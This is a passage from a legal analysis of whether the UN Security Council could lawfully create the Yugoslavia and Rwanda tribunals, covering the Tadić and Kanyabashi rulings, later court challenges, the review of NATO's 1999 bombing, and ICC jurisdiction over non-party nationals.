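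The ICTY had grown more cautious by then. As the Special Tribunal for Lebanon recounted, an amendment to the ICTY's rules after Tadić defined "jurisdiction" narrowly, and its appeals judges then rejected challenges that fell outside the definition. The amendment did not overrule the Tadić decision, but it closed the procedural route he had used. In 2006, when a defendant disputed the effect of a Council resolution extending a judge's mandate, the appeals judges considered the dispute "without assuming competence to adjudicate on the validity" of the resolution. At the Rwanda tribunal, trial judges considered a challenge to the tribunal's legality in 1997, but left it to the Council to decide whether a threat to the peace existed. In 2001, other trial judges there held that they could not assess the legality of Council decisions at all. Tadić is an important precedent, but later judges have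 not treated it as settled law.

### Judges with an interest in the answer

Judges who rule that their own court was founded unlawfully abolish it and lose their posts. Sidhwa acknowledged that even an appeal to other judges of the same tribunal might not look strictly impartial. He answered that the judges had to decide the question "fearlessly", even against their own interests.

Baragwanath admitted that judges in this position have an interest in the outcome and would pass the decision to another court if they could. He relied on the principle of necessity, which allows an interested judge to sit when no other tribunal is available. A court without lawful existence also seems to have no authority to declare itself unlawful. Baragwanath dealt with this problem by treating the court as having authority in practice until there is a decision to the contrary.

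Judges who refuse to review their court's legality still have a conflict of interest, because refusing also keeps the court open. It is unclear from the record how much this conflict matters. The judges in Tadić and the Lebanon case all rejected the challenges, which is what one would expect if the Council had acted lawfully, but also if the judges were reluctant to close their own court.

### Choices for a founder

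If founders don't specify in the founding text whether a court can judge its own legality, they cannot know how its judges will decide. Without such a provision, the Yugoslavia tribunal's judges in The Hague held in 1995 that they had this power, while the judges in the Lebanon case held that they did not.

The founding text can provide for review, in which case it should specify who may bring a challenge, by what date and on what grounds. The Tadić judges' "manifest contradiction" and Baragwanath's clear breach of authority are possible thresholds, and both would protect the body from constant litigation over the Council's political judgment. The text should also say what happens to earlier decisions if a challenge succeeds, a question neither court had to resolve. An inspection agency would need a separate panel of judges to hear challenges, because the Tadić reasoning depends on the Council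 having created a court, and inspectors do not acquire judicial powers merely by being independent.

A founder can instead exclude review. After Tadić, the safest place to do so is the founding text rather than rules the body writes later, though judges might still resist an exclusion that threatened their independence. An exclusion also does not bind courts elsewhere. In the *Kadi* case of 2008, the European Court of Justice reviewed a European regulation that carried out a Council resolution, though it said it could not review the resolution itself. Courts could similarly hold up the work of a body that relies on national authorities to seize equipment or arrest people. Sidhwa feared that if states had serious doubts about a Council decision and no speedy remedy, they might even band together to defy it or leave the UN.

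The remaining option is an outside reviewer, so that judges do not have to rule on the legality of the body they sit on. Baragwanath thought the ICJ would have been the most appropriate forum if anyone had referred the matter to it. The best time to request an ICJ opinion would be before the body makes its first contested decision, when an adverse opinion would do the least damage. But ICJ advisory opinions do not bind the organ that requests them, and individuals cannot request one.

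Powerful states have resisted a formal right to such review before. *Judicial Control of Security Council Decisions*, Wolfrum's report for the Institute of International Law, describes a Belgian proposal from 1945 that would have let a state in a dispute before the Council ask the international court whether a Council decision infringed its essential rights. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China spoke against it, and one objection was that review would give an aggressor more time. Any permanent member could still veto a founding resolution that contained a similar right. However, the General Assembly can request an advisory opinion without the Council's agreement, and no state has a veto there.

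## Did the Charter allow the Council to create a court?

After ruling that they could examine resolution 827, the ICTY's appeals judges had to decide whether the Council had acted within its powers. Tadić's lawyers argued that only a treaty or an amendment to the UN Charter could establish an international criminal court, that the Charter's drafters never meant the Council to create one, and that a political organ could not produce an impartial tribunal. They also objected that the General Assembly had played no part in creating the tribunal, that the Council had not set up tribunals for comparable wars, and that this one had not brought peace.

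The ICTY's appeal judges reduced most of this to three questions about Chapter VII. Was there a threat to the peace? If so, could the Council take any measure it liked, or only the kinds described in Articles 41 and 42? And if it had to stay within those articles, which do not mention a court, how could it create one? They then considered two further complaints, about the right to a court "established by law" and about the tribunal's primacy over national courts. They let the trial judges' treatment of the remaining arguments stand.

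### Was there a threat to the peace?

Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists and what to do about it. The ICTY appeals judges called this discretion very wide but not unlimited. The Charter is the treaty that created the UN and serves as its constitution, so the Council cannot exceed the UN's powers or ignore how the Charter divides them among the UN's organs. Article 24 ties the Council to the UN's purposes and principles and requires it to report to the General Assembly every year. The judges concluded that the Charter does not treat the Council as *legibus solutus*, or unbound by law.

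The appeals judges in Tadić did not define the limits of the Council's power to find a threat to the peace. They wrote that aggression lends itself to a legal test, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept", though a finding must at least stay within the Charter's purposes and principles. They saw no need to go further, because fighting in the former Yugoslavia had begun long before resolution 827 and Tadić no longer disputed the Council's finding.

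The judges also considered what would follow if the Yugoslav conflict were only a civil war. The Council had already treated internal conflicts as threats to the peace, in the Congo in the early 1960s and more recently in Liberia and Somalia. The General Assembly had encouraged or even requested some of these decisions, which suggested that UN members generally understood Article 39 to cover civil wars. This wider support matters because an organ arguably does not acquire a power just by exercising it repeatedly. The practice is good evidence about civil wars, but it does not settle whether the Council could find a threat to the peace in a danger unconnected with any war, as it would probably need to do to found an AI oversight body by resolution.

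The Rwanda tribunal had to decide an issue that Tadić conceded, whether the conflict threatened international peace. Joseph Kanyabashi, a former mayor charged with genocide, argued that the Rwandan conflict was internal and that the atrocities had ended before the Council created the tribunal in November 1994. The trial judges rejected his challenge on 18 June 1997. Morris (1998), in *Prosecutor v. Kanyabashi, Decision on Jurisdiction*, quotes their reasoning that a massive wave of refugees, many of them armed, had crossed into neighbouring countries and could destabilise the areas where they settled. The judges also thought the make-up of the population in some border regions suggested that the conflict might spread. They added that the end of the killing did not by itself restore peace, which could not be adequately re-established "without justice being done".

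This last argument gives the Council wide discretion, because if peace is incomplete until courts have punished the guilty, a threat to peace can outlast a war by many years. The refugee evidence supports the ruling better, since it concerned a danger that other countries still faced in late 1994.

The Rwanda judges also declared that the Council's assessments of threats are "not justiciable", meaning that a court cannot rule on them, because they depend on social and political factors that judges cannot weigh objectively. Yet in the same decision they took judicial notice of the refugee crisis, accepting it as fact without requiring proof, and used it to show that the Council's finding was sound. The Tadić judges had left at least some room for a court to reject a finding that contradicted the Charter's purposes. No appeal ruling resolved the difference. Kanyabashi's lawyers filed a notice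 of appeal without proper grounds, received more time to correct it, and withdrew it on 6 August 1997.

### Does Article 41 cover a court?

The next dispute was about which measures the Council could take once it had found a threat. Article 39 refers to measures taken "in accordance with Articles 41 and 42", and the ICTY appeals judges thought those two articles offered so wide a choice that there was no reason to look for a broader power. They therefore did not rely on some lawyers' reading of Chapter VII as giving the Council a general power to do whatever peace requires. This meant that the tribunal had to fit under Article 41 or Article 42.

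Resolution 827 invoked Chapter VII without naming an article, so the judges had to identify one. They ruled out Articles 42 and 40, which left Article 41. Article 42 concerns military force. Article 40 lets the Council order provisional measures, such as a ceasefire, to stop a situation getting worse, and a court that delivers final judgments is not a provisional measure. Provisional measures also fall outside the exception for enforcement action in Article 2(7), and lawyers disagree about whether they bind states.

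Tadić's lawyers made two arguments against using Article 41 to create the tribunal. The first was that the article's examples are all economic or political, not judicial. The second was that they are all things that states do, whereas the UN itself would run the tribunal.

The judges answered that the list is illustrative. Under Article 41, measures "may include" the examples, and the only requirement is that the measures do not involve armed force, which the judges called "a negative definition".

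For the second argument, the judges looked at the article's grammar. The first part of its first sentence lets the Council choose measures that "give effect to its decisions", and the second part lets it ask UN members to carry them out. The judges read the first part as general enough to cover action by UN institutions as well as by states, and the second as dealing specifically with action by states. On this reading, the examples that follow illustrate only the second part, which would explain why they are all things that states do.

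The judges also reasoned that if the UN can act through its members, it must be able to act directly through its own organs when it has the means. They called action by states a "second best", which the UN uses because it lacks resources of its own.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because prosecuting individuals is a different kind of power from imposing sanctions and may be a more intrusive one. A government that carries out sanctions keeps some control over how its officials apply them to people in its territory, while a court that prosecutes individuals takes over a function that normally belongs to governments. A state could have accepted the Council's power to impose sanctions in 1945 without accepting a power to create such a court.

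A critic could also read the examples in Article 41 more strictly. Lawyers often interpret general words in light of the specific examples beside them, and every example in the article puts pressure on a state by cutting its ties with others. Prosecuting a local politician such as Tadić doesn't do that. If a measure only had to avoid armed force, the Council could impose almost anything else, and readers could learn very little from the list about what the drafters had agreed to.

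But the text also requires measures to "give effect" to the Council's decisions, a limit the judges might have used more. In 1992 the Council had demanded that the warring parties stop violating humanitarian law, and a court that punishes people who continue those violations gives effect to that demand. Read this way, Article 41 can include a tribunal without including every measure short of war. The Council had also already set up inspection and compensation bodies for Iraq, so creating an institution to carry out its decisions was not new in 1993.

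The appeals judges concluded that the tribunal fell "squarely within" Article 41. That conclusion is defensible, but "squarely" overstates it, because Article 41 does not mention courts and the judges arrived at it partly by ruling out other articles. A later Council could name Article 41 in its resolution so that judges would not have to work out which article it had used.

### How can a body without judicial powers create judges?

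Tadić's lawyers argued that because the Council is not a court, it has no judicial power and so could not give any to a subsidiary organ.

The ICTY judges agreed that the Council has no judicial powers. It makes decisions and carries them out, they wrote, though it sometimes makes findings that resemble a court's. But they denied that it had delegated anything to the tribunal or taken over a function that the Charter reserves for another UN organ. They held that the Council had created the tribunal as an instrument for its main task, maintaining peace.

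The judges in Tadić cited two precedents involving the General Assembly. In 1956 the Assembly created the UN Emergency Force in the Middle East, although the Assembly had no military or police powers of its own. Some years earlier it had founded the UN Administrative Tribunal to hear staff disputes, although it was not itself a court. In its 1954 opinion on that tribunal, the ICJ answered much the same objection by finding that the Assembly had used its Charter power to regulate relations with staff, rather than delegating its own functions.

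These examples show that a UN organ can create a body with functions the organ itself lacks. They are weaker evidence of how much power the new body can have. The Charter expressly lets the Assembly make staff regulations, and the staff tribunal dealt with the UN's own employees. The 1956 force entered Egypt with the Egyptian government's consent. The ICTY could imprison people who had never worked for the UN, and its authority did not depend on the agreement of the states concerned. That extra authority had to come from Chapter VII, so the answer on delegation holds only if the answer on Article 41 is also right.

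The same reasoning helps explain why the judges could be independent. The Council had no judicial power of its own, so it could not claim to be lending that power to the tribunal and supervising its use. It had created a different kind of body and had to let the tribunal work as a court.

In Kanyabashi's case, the defence challenged that independence. The Rwanda tribunal's statute required it to report to the Council each year, which the defence treated as a sign of political control. The prosecutor replied that reporting was discretionary. According to Morris, the judges held that it was mandatory, but regarded it as a "purely administrative" duty that did not affect judicial decisions, and as a way to keep the international community informed. This view is reasonable as long as the reports cover progress and administration and the Council does not use them to press for particular verdicts.

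### Does the tribunal have to succeed?

Tadić's lawyers argued that the tribunal "has neither promoted, nor was capable of promoting" peace. Events gave their argument some support. The war was still going on in the autumn of 1995, more than two years after resolution 827. That July, while the trial judges were considering Tadić's challenge, Bosnian Serb forces had killed some 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica.

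The ICTY appeals judges called it a "total misconception" to test a measure's legality by whether it later succeeded. The Charter leaves the choice of response to the Council because it involves a political assessment of complicated and changing events. The tribunal was also only one of many measures the Council had taken in the former Yugoslavia.

The legality of a Council measure can hardly depend on whether it succeeds. If it did, nobody could know whether to obey the Council until the crisis was over, and lawful sanctions might become unlawful months after the Council imposed them.

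But this reply deals properly with only one of the defence's two claims. Whether a measure could plausibly help can be judged on the day the Council adopts it. A court might require the Council to show a rational connection between the threat and the body it creates, without waiting for results. The appeals judges did not set such a test. They noted only that the Council had wide discretion to assess how suitable a measure was and what it might contribute.

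In resolution 827 the UN Security Council declared itself "convinced" that in the particular circumstances of the former Yugoslavia a tribunal would contribute to restoring peace. The Council offered little evidence for this belief, but the statement linked the tribunal to the threat the Council had just identified. Without a stated link, a defendant would have a much better argument that the measure had no lawful purpose.

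In the Rwanda case, Kanyabashi made the related complaint that the Council was selective, because it had not created courts after earlier atrocities. The judges answered that geopolitical conditions had previously kept the Council from acting, and that past inaction was no reason to leave serious crimes unpunished once it could act. Their reasoning is an adequate response to a defendant who wants to escape trial because others did, but a weaker one to a government that suspects the Council will create courts only for other countries' wars.

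### Established by law

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, and the European Convention on Human Rights both give anyone facing a criminal charge the right to a court "established by law". The American Convention requires a court "previously established by law". Tadić argued that this right was a general principle of international law and that a court founded by "mere executive order" violated it.

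The ICTY appeals judges did not accept that these treaties automatically governed an international court. But they rejected the idea that one could be set up "at the mere whim" of a group of governments, so they considered three possible meanings of the phrase at the international level.

Tadić argued that only a legislature could establish a court. European case law supported him, holding that parliaments must regulate national courts so that the courts do not depend on the discretion of governments. The judges replied that the UN has no parliament and does not divide its organs neatly into a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. A rule based on that division can bind states when they organise their own courts, but it cannot sensibly apply to the UN.

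The phrase could also mean that a body with a limited power to make binding decisions must establish the court. The Council is such a body when it acts under Chapter VII. Tadić argued that because the UN has no legislature, it could create a criminal court only after its members amended the Charter. The judges thought this did not follow, because the Council did not need to be a legislature if the Charter already gave it the power it had used.

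The judges preferred to read "established by law" to mean established in accordance with the rule of law. On this reading, a competent organ must set up the court by the proper procedure and the court must treat defendants fairly, but it need not have existed before the alleged crimes. When states were drafting the Covenant in 1949, Lebanon and Chile unsuccessfully proposed the word "pre-established", which would have ruled out all ad hoc tribunals. The delegate of the Philippines objected that no country could then reorganise its courts, and that a defendant could have challenged the Nuremberg tribunal on the same ground.

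The judges found that the ICTY passed this test. Article 21 of its statute repeated the Covenant's fair trial guarantees almost word for word. Article 13 required judges to have high moral character, impartiality and competence, and the tribunal's rules added protections.

The rule-of-law reading obviously appeals to judges at an international court, because it concerns things that such a court can provide. But it only partly addresses Tadić's objection. He had complained about who created the tribunal, and much of the answer concerned how the tribunal would treat him. A court can give every defendant a fair trial and still have no authority to hold one. The judges avoided this difficulty only by keeping the requirement that a competent organ create the court through proper procedure, and for that they relied on their earlier conclusion about Article 41.

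In 2006, ICTY appeals judges wrote in the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik that the Council had adopted the tribunal's statute under Chapter VII "as a legislator", according to an extract in *Functions and powers*, part of the case-law database of the Residual Mechanism (IRMCT). Critics of Council-created courts had described the Council that way all along. But the 1995 judges had held that the UN had no legislature, and Boutros-Ghali had assured states in 1993 that the Council would not be legislating, since the tribunal would apply existing law. The 2006 wording may refer only to the making of the tribunal's statute.

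The Kanyabashi decision contains a similar tension. The defence argued that the Council had no authority over individuals, and the judges' reply treated some individual criminal responsibility as new. Morris thought they must have meant responsibility for war crimes in internal conflicts, since customary law already clearly covered the tribunal's other crimes. On that interpretation, the Council stayed close to existing law when it created the Rwanda tribunal but went slightly beyond it.

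### Primacy and state sovereignty

In his second ground of appeal, Tadić challenged the ICTY's right to take his case from Germany, arguing that German authorities were prosecuting him diligently and impartially.

The ICTY appeals judges found that Tadić had confused two rules. One applies when a national court has already tried someone, and allows a second trial at the ICTY only if the first was a sham or had certain other serious defects. The other applies to cases still under investigation, as Tadić's was in Germany, and lets the ICTY take over a case that raises significant questions for its other investigations or trials. The tribunal's judges had found that Tadić's case did, so the quality of the German investigation was irrelevant.

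The trial judges had also held that only a state could complain about a violation of its sovereignty. American courts had taken that view, as had Israeli courts in the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The appeals judges disagreed. They reasoned that a person whose liberty is at stake must be able to make a full defence, including one based on the sovereignty of states.

The judges allowed Tadić to raise the argument but rejected it. Article 2(7) protects states' domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and the tribunal was such a measure. Bosnia, where the crimes took place, had not objected to the tribunal's jurisdiction. Both Bosnia and Germany had cooperated with the tribunal, and in April 1995 Bosnia issued a decree on handing cases over.

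The Chapter VII exception matters more than consent. Consent helped in Tadić's case, but the tribunal also claimed authority over states that had not consented. The government in Belgrade, for example, objected to its creation. For such a state, the tribunal had to rely on the exception alone, which applies only if the enforcement measure is lawful. Sovereignty was therefore not much of a separate barrier, because Article 2(7) could not block the tribunal once the judges had accepted it as a measure under Article 41.

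The judges also argued that offences that "shock the conscience of mankind" concern every state, and they cited Italian, Israeli and French courts that had reasoned similarly about war crimes and crimes against humanity. They wrote that "borders should not be considered as a shield". They thought an international tribunal needed primacy over national courts because a state might otherwise charge a war criminal with an ordinary offence, or hold a trial designed to protect him.

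That is a good practical argument for primacy where governments are implicated in the crimes, but it goes too far as a general rule. The judges wrote that such a tribunal "must be endowed with primacy", but the Rome Statute later dealt with the danger of sham trials through complementarity instead. The argument also concerns crimes that practically every state already condemned, so a body that enforced new or disputed rules could not rely on it.

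Tadić's last objection was *jus de non evocando*, the principle that nobody may remove a person from the court that would normally try them. He cited the constitutions of seven countries, including Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. The appeals judges answered that the principle was meant to stop governments from setting up special courts for political offences in times of unrest, without guarantees of a fair trial. They saw no such danger in an international tribunal that protected the rights of the accused. The trial judges had conceded that states lost some sovereignty, but said this happened when the UN's founding members adopted the Charter.

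### The critics

Some of the doubts came from governments that voted for the tribunal. When the Council adopted resolution 827, China said that an international court should normally be created by treaty and that the tribunal's priority over national courts was hard to reconcile with states' judicial sovereignty. It accepted the tribunal as a special arrangement for the former Yugoslavia and did not want it to become a precedent. Brazil would also have preferred a treaty. It was not convinced that the Council had resolved the legal difficulties, but said it voted in favour because the situation was exceptionally grave.

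Earlier that year, in the debate on resolution 808, Brazil had argued more broadly that the Council's powers come from the UN's members, so the Council cannot enlarge them through creative interpretation. This is the most serious challenge to the Tadić reasoning, because much of that reasoning depends on reading brief, general words widely. The appeals judges agreed with Brazil's principle when they described the Council's powers as specific and limited, but departed from it in practice by finding that Article 41 excluded only the use of force.

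Academic critics have gone further. After reviewing the scholarly debate and the Tadić decision, Škulić and Škundrić concluded in *The Legality of Creation of the International Criminal Tribunal for Former Yugoslavia* that Chapter VII did not give the Council authority to create the ICTY and that its creation was unlawful. Kreća, who has sat as a judge at the ICJ, approaches both ad hoc tribunals from the principle of sovereignty in *The Principle of Sovereignty and International Criminal Tribunals for the Former Yugoslavia*. He uses sovereignty to mean a state's independence within the rules of international law rather than absolute freedom. On that view, a state must accept the limits it agreed to in the Charter, so the dispute still depends on what the Charter's members agreed to.

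Defenders of the tribunal can point to the General Assembly's support for it. The ICTY appeals judges noted that the Assembly had elected the tribunal's judges, approved its budget and supported its work in several resolutions between December 1993 and December 1994. This answers the complaint that most UN members had no part in the tribunal's creation, because an Assembly majority that considered the court unlawful could have refused to pay for it.

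Support from the Assembly is weaker evidence of what the Charter originally allowed. The Assembly cannot give the Council a power it lacks under the Charter, and a state might vote to fund a tribunal because it wanted the trials, whatever it thought of the legal argument. But lawyers use the later conduct of a treaty's members to interpret unclear words, and here the conduct was consistent. The Council created the Rwanda tribunal eighteen months after the first one, although China had hoped the first would not set a precedent. It made the same finding of a continuing threat to the peace in resolution 955, which the ICRC's *The Statute and annex Art. 1 to 11* reproduces. Each new institution, and each year of elections and budgets, made it harder to argue that UN members understood Chapter VII to forbid such courts.

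The argument that the Council lacked the power to create the tribunal is therefore strongest if the Charter is read as its drafters understood it in 1945, when nobody proposed that the Council should found criminal courts, and much weaker if it is read as UN members have understood it since 1993. Most international lawyers give considerable weight to that later understanding, which is why the result in Tadić has remained more widely accepted than some of the ruling's arguments.

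### Did any outside court confirm the ruling?

Critics also objected that the tribunal had upheld the authority of the body that created it. The Kanyabashi decision does not answer this objection, because the Rwanda tribunal's judges also owed their posts to the Council and relied on Tadić to interpret "established by law". That tribunal later cited both decisions when it rejected a similar challenge by Elizaphan Ntakirutimana, a pastor accused of genocide. Independent confirmation that the Council could create a court would have to come from courts it had not created.

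Several defendants gave such courts the opportunity. Mladen Naletilić, a Croatian citizen, was in custody in Croatia on suspicion of kidnapping and murder when the ICTY asked for him. In October 1999 he challenged his surrender before the European Court of Human Rights. His lawyer, Krešimir Krsnik, told journalists that he wanted to start a debate about whether the ICTY was legal. According to the Croatian news agency Hina, he argued that "big powers" had created it without a legal basis and that nobody could set up a court for only one or two nations. Krsnik also asked Croatia's Constitutional Court to halt the surrender, but Naletilić was in The Hague by the spring of 2000.

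On 4 May 2000 the European Court of Human Rights declared the application inadmissible in *Naletilić v. Croatia (dec.)* (2000). It distinguished surrender to an international court from ordinary extradition and found that the ICTY's statute and rules offered the necessary guarantees, including impartiality and independence. This finding supports the Tadić judges' conclusion about fair trials. Krsnik had wanted a debate on the Council's powers, but the court did not separately analyse them or Article 41.

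Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Yugoslavia, was transferred to the ICTY in The Hague in June 2001. He asked a Dutch court there to order his release, arguing that the tribunal was unlawful. In August the judge refused to take the case because the Netherlands had transferred jurisdiction over such requests to the tribunal. Milošević then applied to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his application in March 2002 because he had not taken his case through the higher Dutch courts (*Milosevic v. The Netherlands*, 2002). The court therefore did not need to decide whether the tribunal was lawful.

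Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whom the ICTY had convicted over the siege of Sarajevo, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that his trial had been unfair. In *Stanislav Galic v the Netherlands* (2009), the court held that the Netherlands was not responsible for the tribunal's acts merely because the tribunal sat in The Hague. Galić could not bring a case against the UN in that court either, because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

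Ntakirutimana was living in Texas when the Rwanda tribunal sought him, and he argued in the American courts as well that the Council could not create a criminal court. In 1999 a federal appeals court allowed his surrender, but it too declined to address that argument, because its review in such cases was narrow.

These decisions helped the tribunals greatly in practice, because they kept defendants from using national or regional courts to stop their trials. They do much less to confirm the Tadić reasoning, because the judges mostly avoided the question or assumed the tribunal was legal, and none of them worked through the tests that the ICTY had applied to itself. The ICJ never gave an opinion on the question, although in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it treated the ICTY's factual findings at trial as highly persuasive. It is unlikely to have done so if it had considered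 the tribunal unlawful.

### What a founding resolution should contain

To satisfy the tests in Tadić and Kanyabashi, the Council should include the following in a resolution that founds a court or a similar body:

- A finding under Article 39 that a particular situation threatens international peace, with enough facts to show the danger. If the situation is internal, the resolution should explain how it could affect other states.
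- A statement that the Council is acting under Chapter VII. Naming Article 41 is not essential, but it would remove an argument that the ICTY had to settle for itself.
- A mandate that does not involve armed force and that gives effect to the Council's decisions about the situation.
- An explanation of how the body is expected to help restore or maintain peace. The Council does not have to prove that it will succeed.
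- Independence in individual cases, if the body has judicial functions. Any duty to report to the Council should be administrative.
- Fair trial guarantees in the founding text, if the body can punish or detain people, and crimes that already existed in law when the accused acted.
- A duty on states to cooperate and, if the body is to override national authorities, an express rule on when it can do so.

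## Whom each court can try, and whether states hand them over

A court's founding text determines whom it may try, but neither the ICTY nor the ICC has had its own police, so governments largely decide who stands trial. Duško Tadić stood trial because German police arrested him and Germany sent him to The Hague. When the appeals judges ruled against him in October 1995, the ICTY had indicted dozens of other people but had almost none of them in custody.

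The ICTY could try only crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, but every UN member had to help it. The ICC covers far more of the world, though usually only its member states have to help it.

### Everyone in one territory

Boutros-Ghali's draft of Article 1, in the 1993 United Nations report, gave the tribunal power over "persons responsible for serious violations of international humanitarian law" in the former Yugoslavia since 1991. It limited the tribunal by subject, place and date, but did not mention nationality. Another article included the territory's airspace and coastal waters. The tribunal could therefore try a foreign volunteer, a UN peacekeeper or a foreign pilot for war crimes committed there, without their governments' consent.

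The Yugoslavia tribunal's jurisdiction included citizens of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Their governments could have written an exemption into resolution 827, as the Council later did when it referred situations to the ICC, but in 1993 they apparently saw no need for one. The resolution also left the end date open, so the tribunal still had jurisdiction when a new war began in Kosovo in 1998.

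### The review of NATO's bombing

From 24 March to 9 June 1999, NATO bombed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) over its forces' conduct in Kosovo. Three permanent members of the Security Council, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, took part. Academics, lawyers acting for Yugoslavia and a Russian parliamentary commission sent the ICTY prosecutor complaints that NATO had committed war crimes. On 14 May, the prosecutor, Louise Arbour, set up a committee to assess them.

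Her office did not doubt that it had jurisdiction. The ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000) explained that the tribunal covered all potential war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, so its prosecutors had to consider the complaints. The statement called the situation "quite unforeseen when the Tribunal came into existence".

The committee asked whether the rules NATO had allegedly broken were well enough established to support a prosecution, and whether credible information tended to show that individuals had committed crimes. According to the ICTY's *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, it examined the attacks that had killed the most civilians, and some others. NATO had hit a refugee convoy near Djakovica, killing 70 to 75 people, and the Serbian state television building, killing 16. The committee thought the death toll at the television station was high but not clearly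 disproportionate, assuming the building was a legitimate target. NATO had also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The committee accepted the American explanation that intelligence staff had mistaken the embassy for a military procurement office, and it did not think the aircrew or senior leaders should face charges.

Yugoslavia had documented about 495 civilian deaths. Based on that figure, the committee saw no evidence of genocide or crimes against humanity. It recommended against any investigation because in every case either the law was unclear or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence to charge a suitable defendant. Carla Del Ponte, who had succeeded Arbour, accepted the recommendation and told the Security Council on 2 June 2000 that she had done so.

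The committee worked only from documents. It did not visit Yugoslavia or interview anyone who had planned or flown the attacks, and it tended to assume that NATO's press statements were honest. In February 2000 the prosecutor's office sent NATO questions about specific incidents, and three months later NATO sent a general reply that did not address those incidents. The committee's doubt about finding evidence is therefore partly circular, because prosecutors normally investigate to obtain evidence that the other side has not volunteered. Its conclusion may still have been right, because a bombing error that kills civilians is not necessarily a war crime.

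In the Council, Russia's delegate called Del Ponte's decision on NATO premature and wanted a thorough investigation of each allegation, and China's delegate asked for evidence to support the decision (United Nations, 2000). According to the Security Council's record of the meeting, Del Ponte had begun her remarks on NATO by saying that the matter did not concern the Council. She was legally right, because the Council had no authority over her decisions in individual cases. But her office relied on NATO governments for arrests and intelligence, and it never had to test whether they would surrender one of their own officers.

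### Three cases under the Rome Statute

Article 13 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute allows a state party or the Security Council to refer a situation to the court, and the prosecutor to open an investigation without a referral. Under Article 12, a compromise reached at Rome, the court can try a case without a Council referral only if the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state has joined the statute or accepted the court's jurisdiction.

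| Suspect | Can the ICC act without the Council? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A state party's national, anywhere | Yes | British soldiers in Iraq |
| A non-party's national, on a state party's territory | Yes, except for aggression | US personnel in Afghanistan |
| A non-party's national, at home | Only if the home state accepts jurisdiction | Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan |

The International Criminal Court can try a member state's nationals for crimes committed in a country that has not joined the treaty. Iraq has not joined, but the United Kingdom has, so the prosecutor could examine claims that British soldiers had abused Iraqi detainees after the 2003 invasion. In December 2020 the prosecutor found a reasonable basis to believe that soldiers had committed war crimes, but closed the examination because she could not conclude that the British authorities were unwilling to investigate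 genuinely. The court had no jurisdiction over American soldiers in Iraq, because neither Iraq nor the United States had joined.

The International Criminal Court can try a national of a non-party state for crimes committed on a party's territory. The same rule applies where the territorial state has only accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Ukraine did before it became a state party in 2025. Russia is not a party, but in March 2023 the court issued a warrant for its president, Vladimir Putin, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine.

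Aggression is an exception. Under Article 15 bis, added in 2010, the court cannot try a non-party's nationals for that crime unless the Council refers the situation. It can therefore try Putin for deporting children from Ukraine but not for invading it. For aggression, states gave non-parties the protection that the United States had sought at Rome for all crimes.

States that have not joined the International Criminal Court sometimes consent to it trying their nationals for crimes committed at home, usually after a change of government. In May 2025 Libya accepted the court's jurisdiction over crimes on its territory from 2011 to the end of 2027, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators.

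South Korea's proposal at Rome would have brought many more people in this last group before the court, because it also allowed a case if the victims' state or the state holding the suspect had joined. The final compromise dropped both of these extra links, which left visiting leaders outside the court's jurisdiction. Kaul's *Preconditions to the Exercise of Jurisdiction* covers South Korea's proposal alongside those from Germany, the United States and the permanent members as a group.

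### The dispute over non-party nationals

The United States still objects, as it did at Rome, that trying its citizens for crimes committed in member countries imposes the treaty on a state that never joined. It also argues that trying officials for carrying out government policy amounts to judging the government. Under a more careful version of the argument, Afghanistan, for example, may try a foreign soldier in its own courts but cannot transfer that power to an international court, whose judges other countries elect and whose verdicts carry far more political weight.

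The International Criminal Court maintains that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed in its members' territory, whatever the suspect's citizenship, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Every state may prosecute foreigners for crimes on its soil, and a state that joins the court's treaty lets the court do so too.

For an ordinary war crime, the court has the better argument. A state's power over crimes in its own territory is the least disputed kind of criminal jurisdiction, and it has never required the consent of a foreign suspect's government. American practice also undercuts the objection. The United States voted to create the ICTY, whose jurisdiction did not depend on the consent of the suspects' governments. President Biden also called the warrant for Putin justified, although the warrant relied on the rule that the United States rejects for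 its own citizens.

The court's position is weaker where the territorial state's powers are in doubt. Palestine has joined the treaty, but Israel has not. Israel argues that Palestine is not a state and that, under the Oslo agreements of the 1990s, Palestinian authorities have no criminal jurisdiction over Israelis to pass on to the court. In 2021 ICC judges held that the court's territorial jurisdiction covered Gaza and the West Bank, but put off ruling on the effect of the Oslo agreements. In November 2024 the court issued warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. Israel challenged the warrants, but pre-trial judges refused to withdraw them, according to the Geneva International Centre for Justice's *Resilient Justice*.

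Customary law normally protects a serving head of state from prosecution in another country's courts. If the ICC only exercises powers delegated by its members, it may have to respect the same limit. However, the court's appeals judges held in 2019 that no such immunity exists before an international court. Under that reasoning, the court is more than an agent of its members, a view the United States objects to.

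In Afghanistan the dispute never reached trial. Appeals judges authorised an investigation in March 2020 that included alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. In September 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced he would focus on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, citing limited resources and the gravity of those groups' crimes. As with NATO in 2000, jurisdiction over a powerful state's personnel led to no charges. The United States still opposed the court, and in November 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio prepared to warn it against enforcing rules that Washington does not recognise, according to AFP's *Rubio to give stark warning to International Criminal Court* (2026).

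### Council referrals and their exemptions

The Security Council can refer a situation in a state that has not joined the ICC to the court, and it has done so twice. In March 2005 it referred Darfur, in western Sudan, through resolution 1593. Eleven members voted in favour, while Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained. In February 2011 it unanimously referred Libya through resolution 1970.

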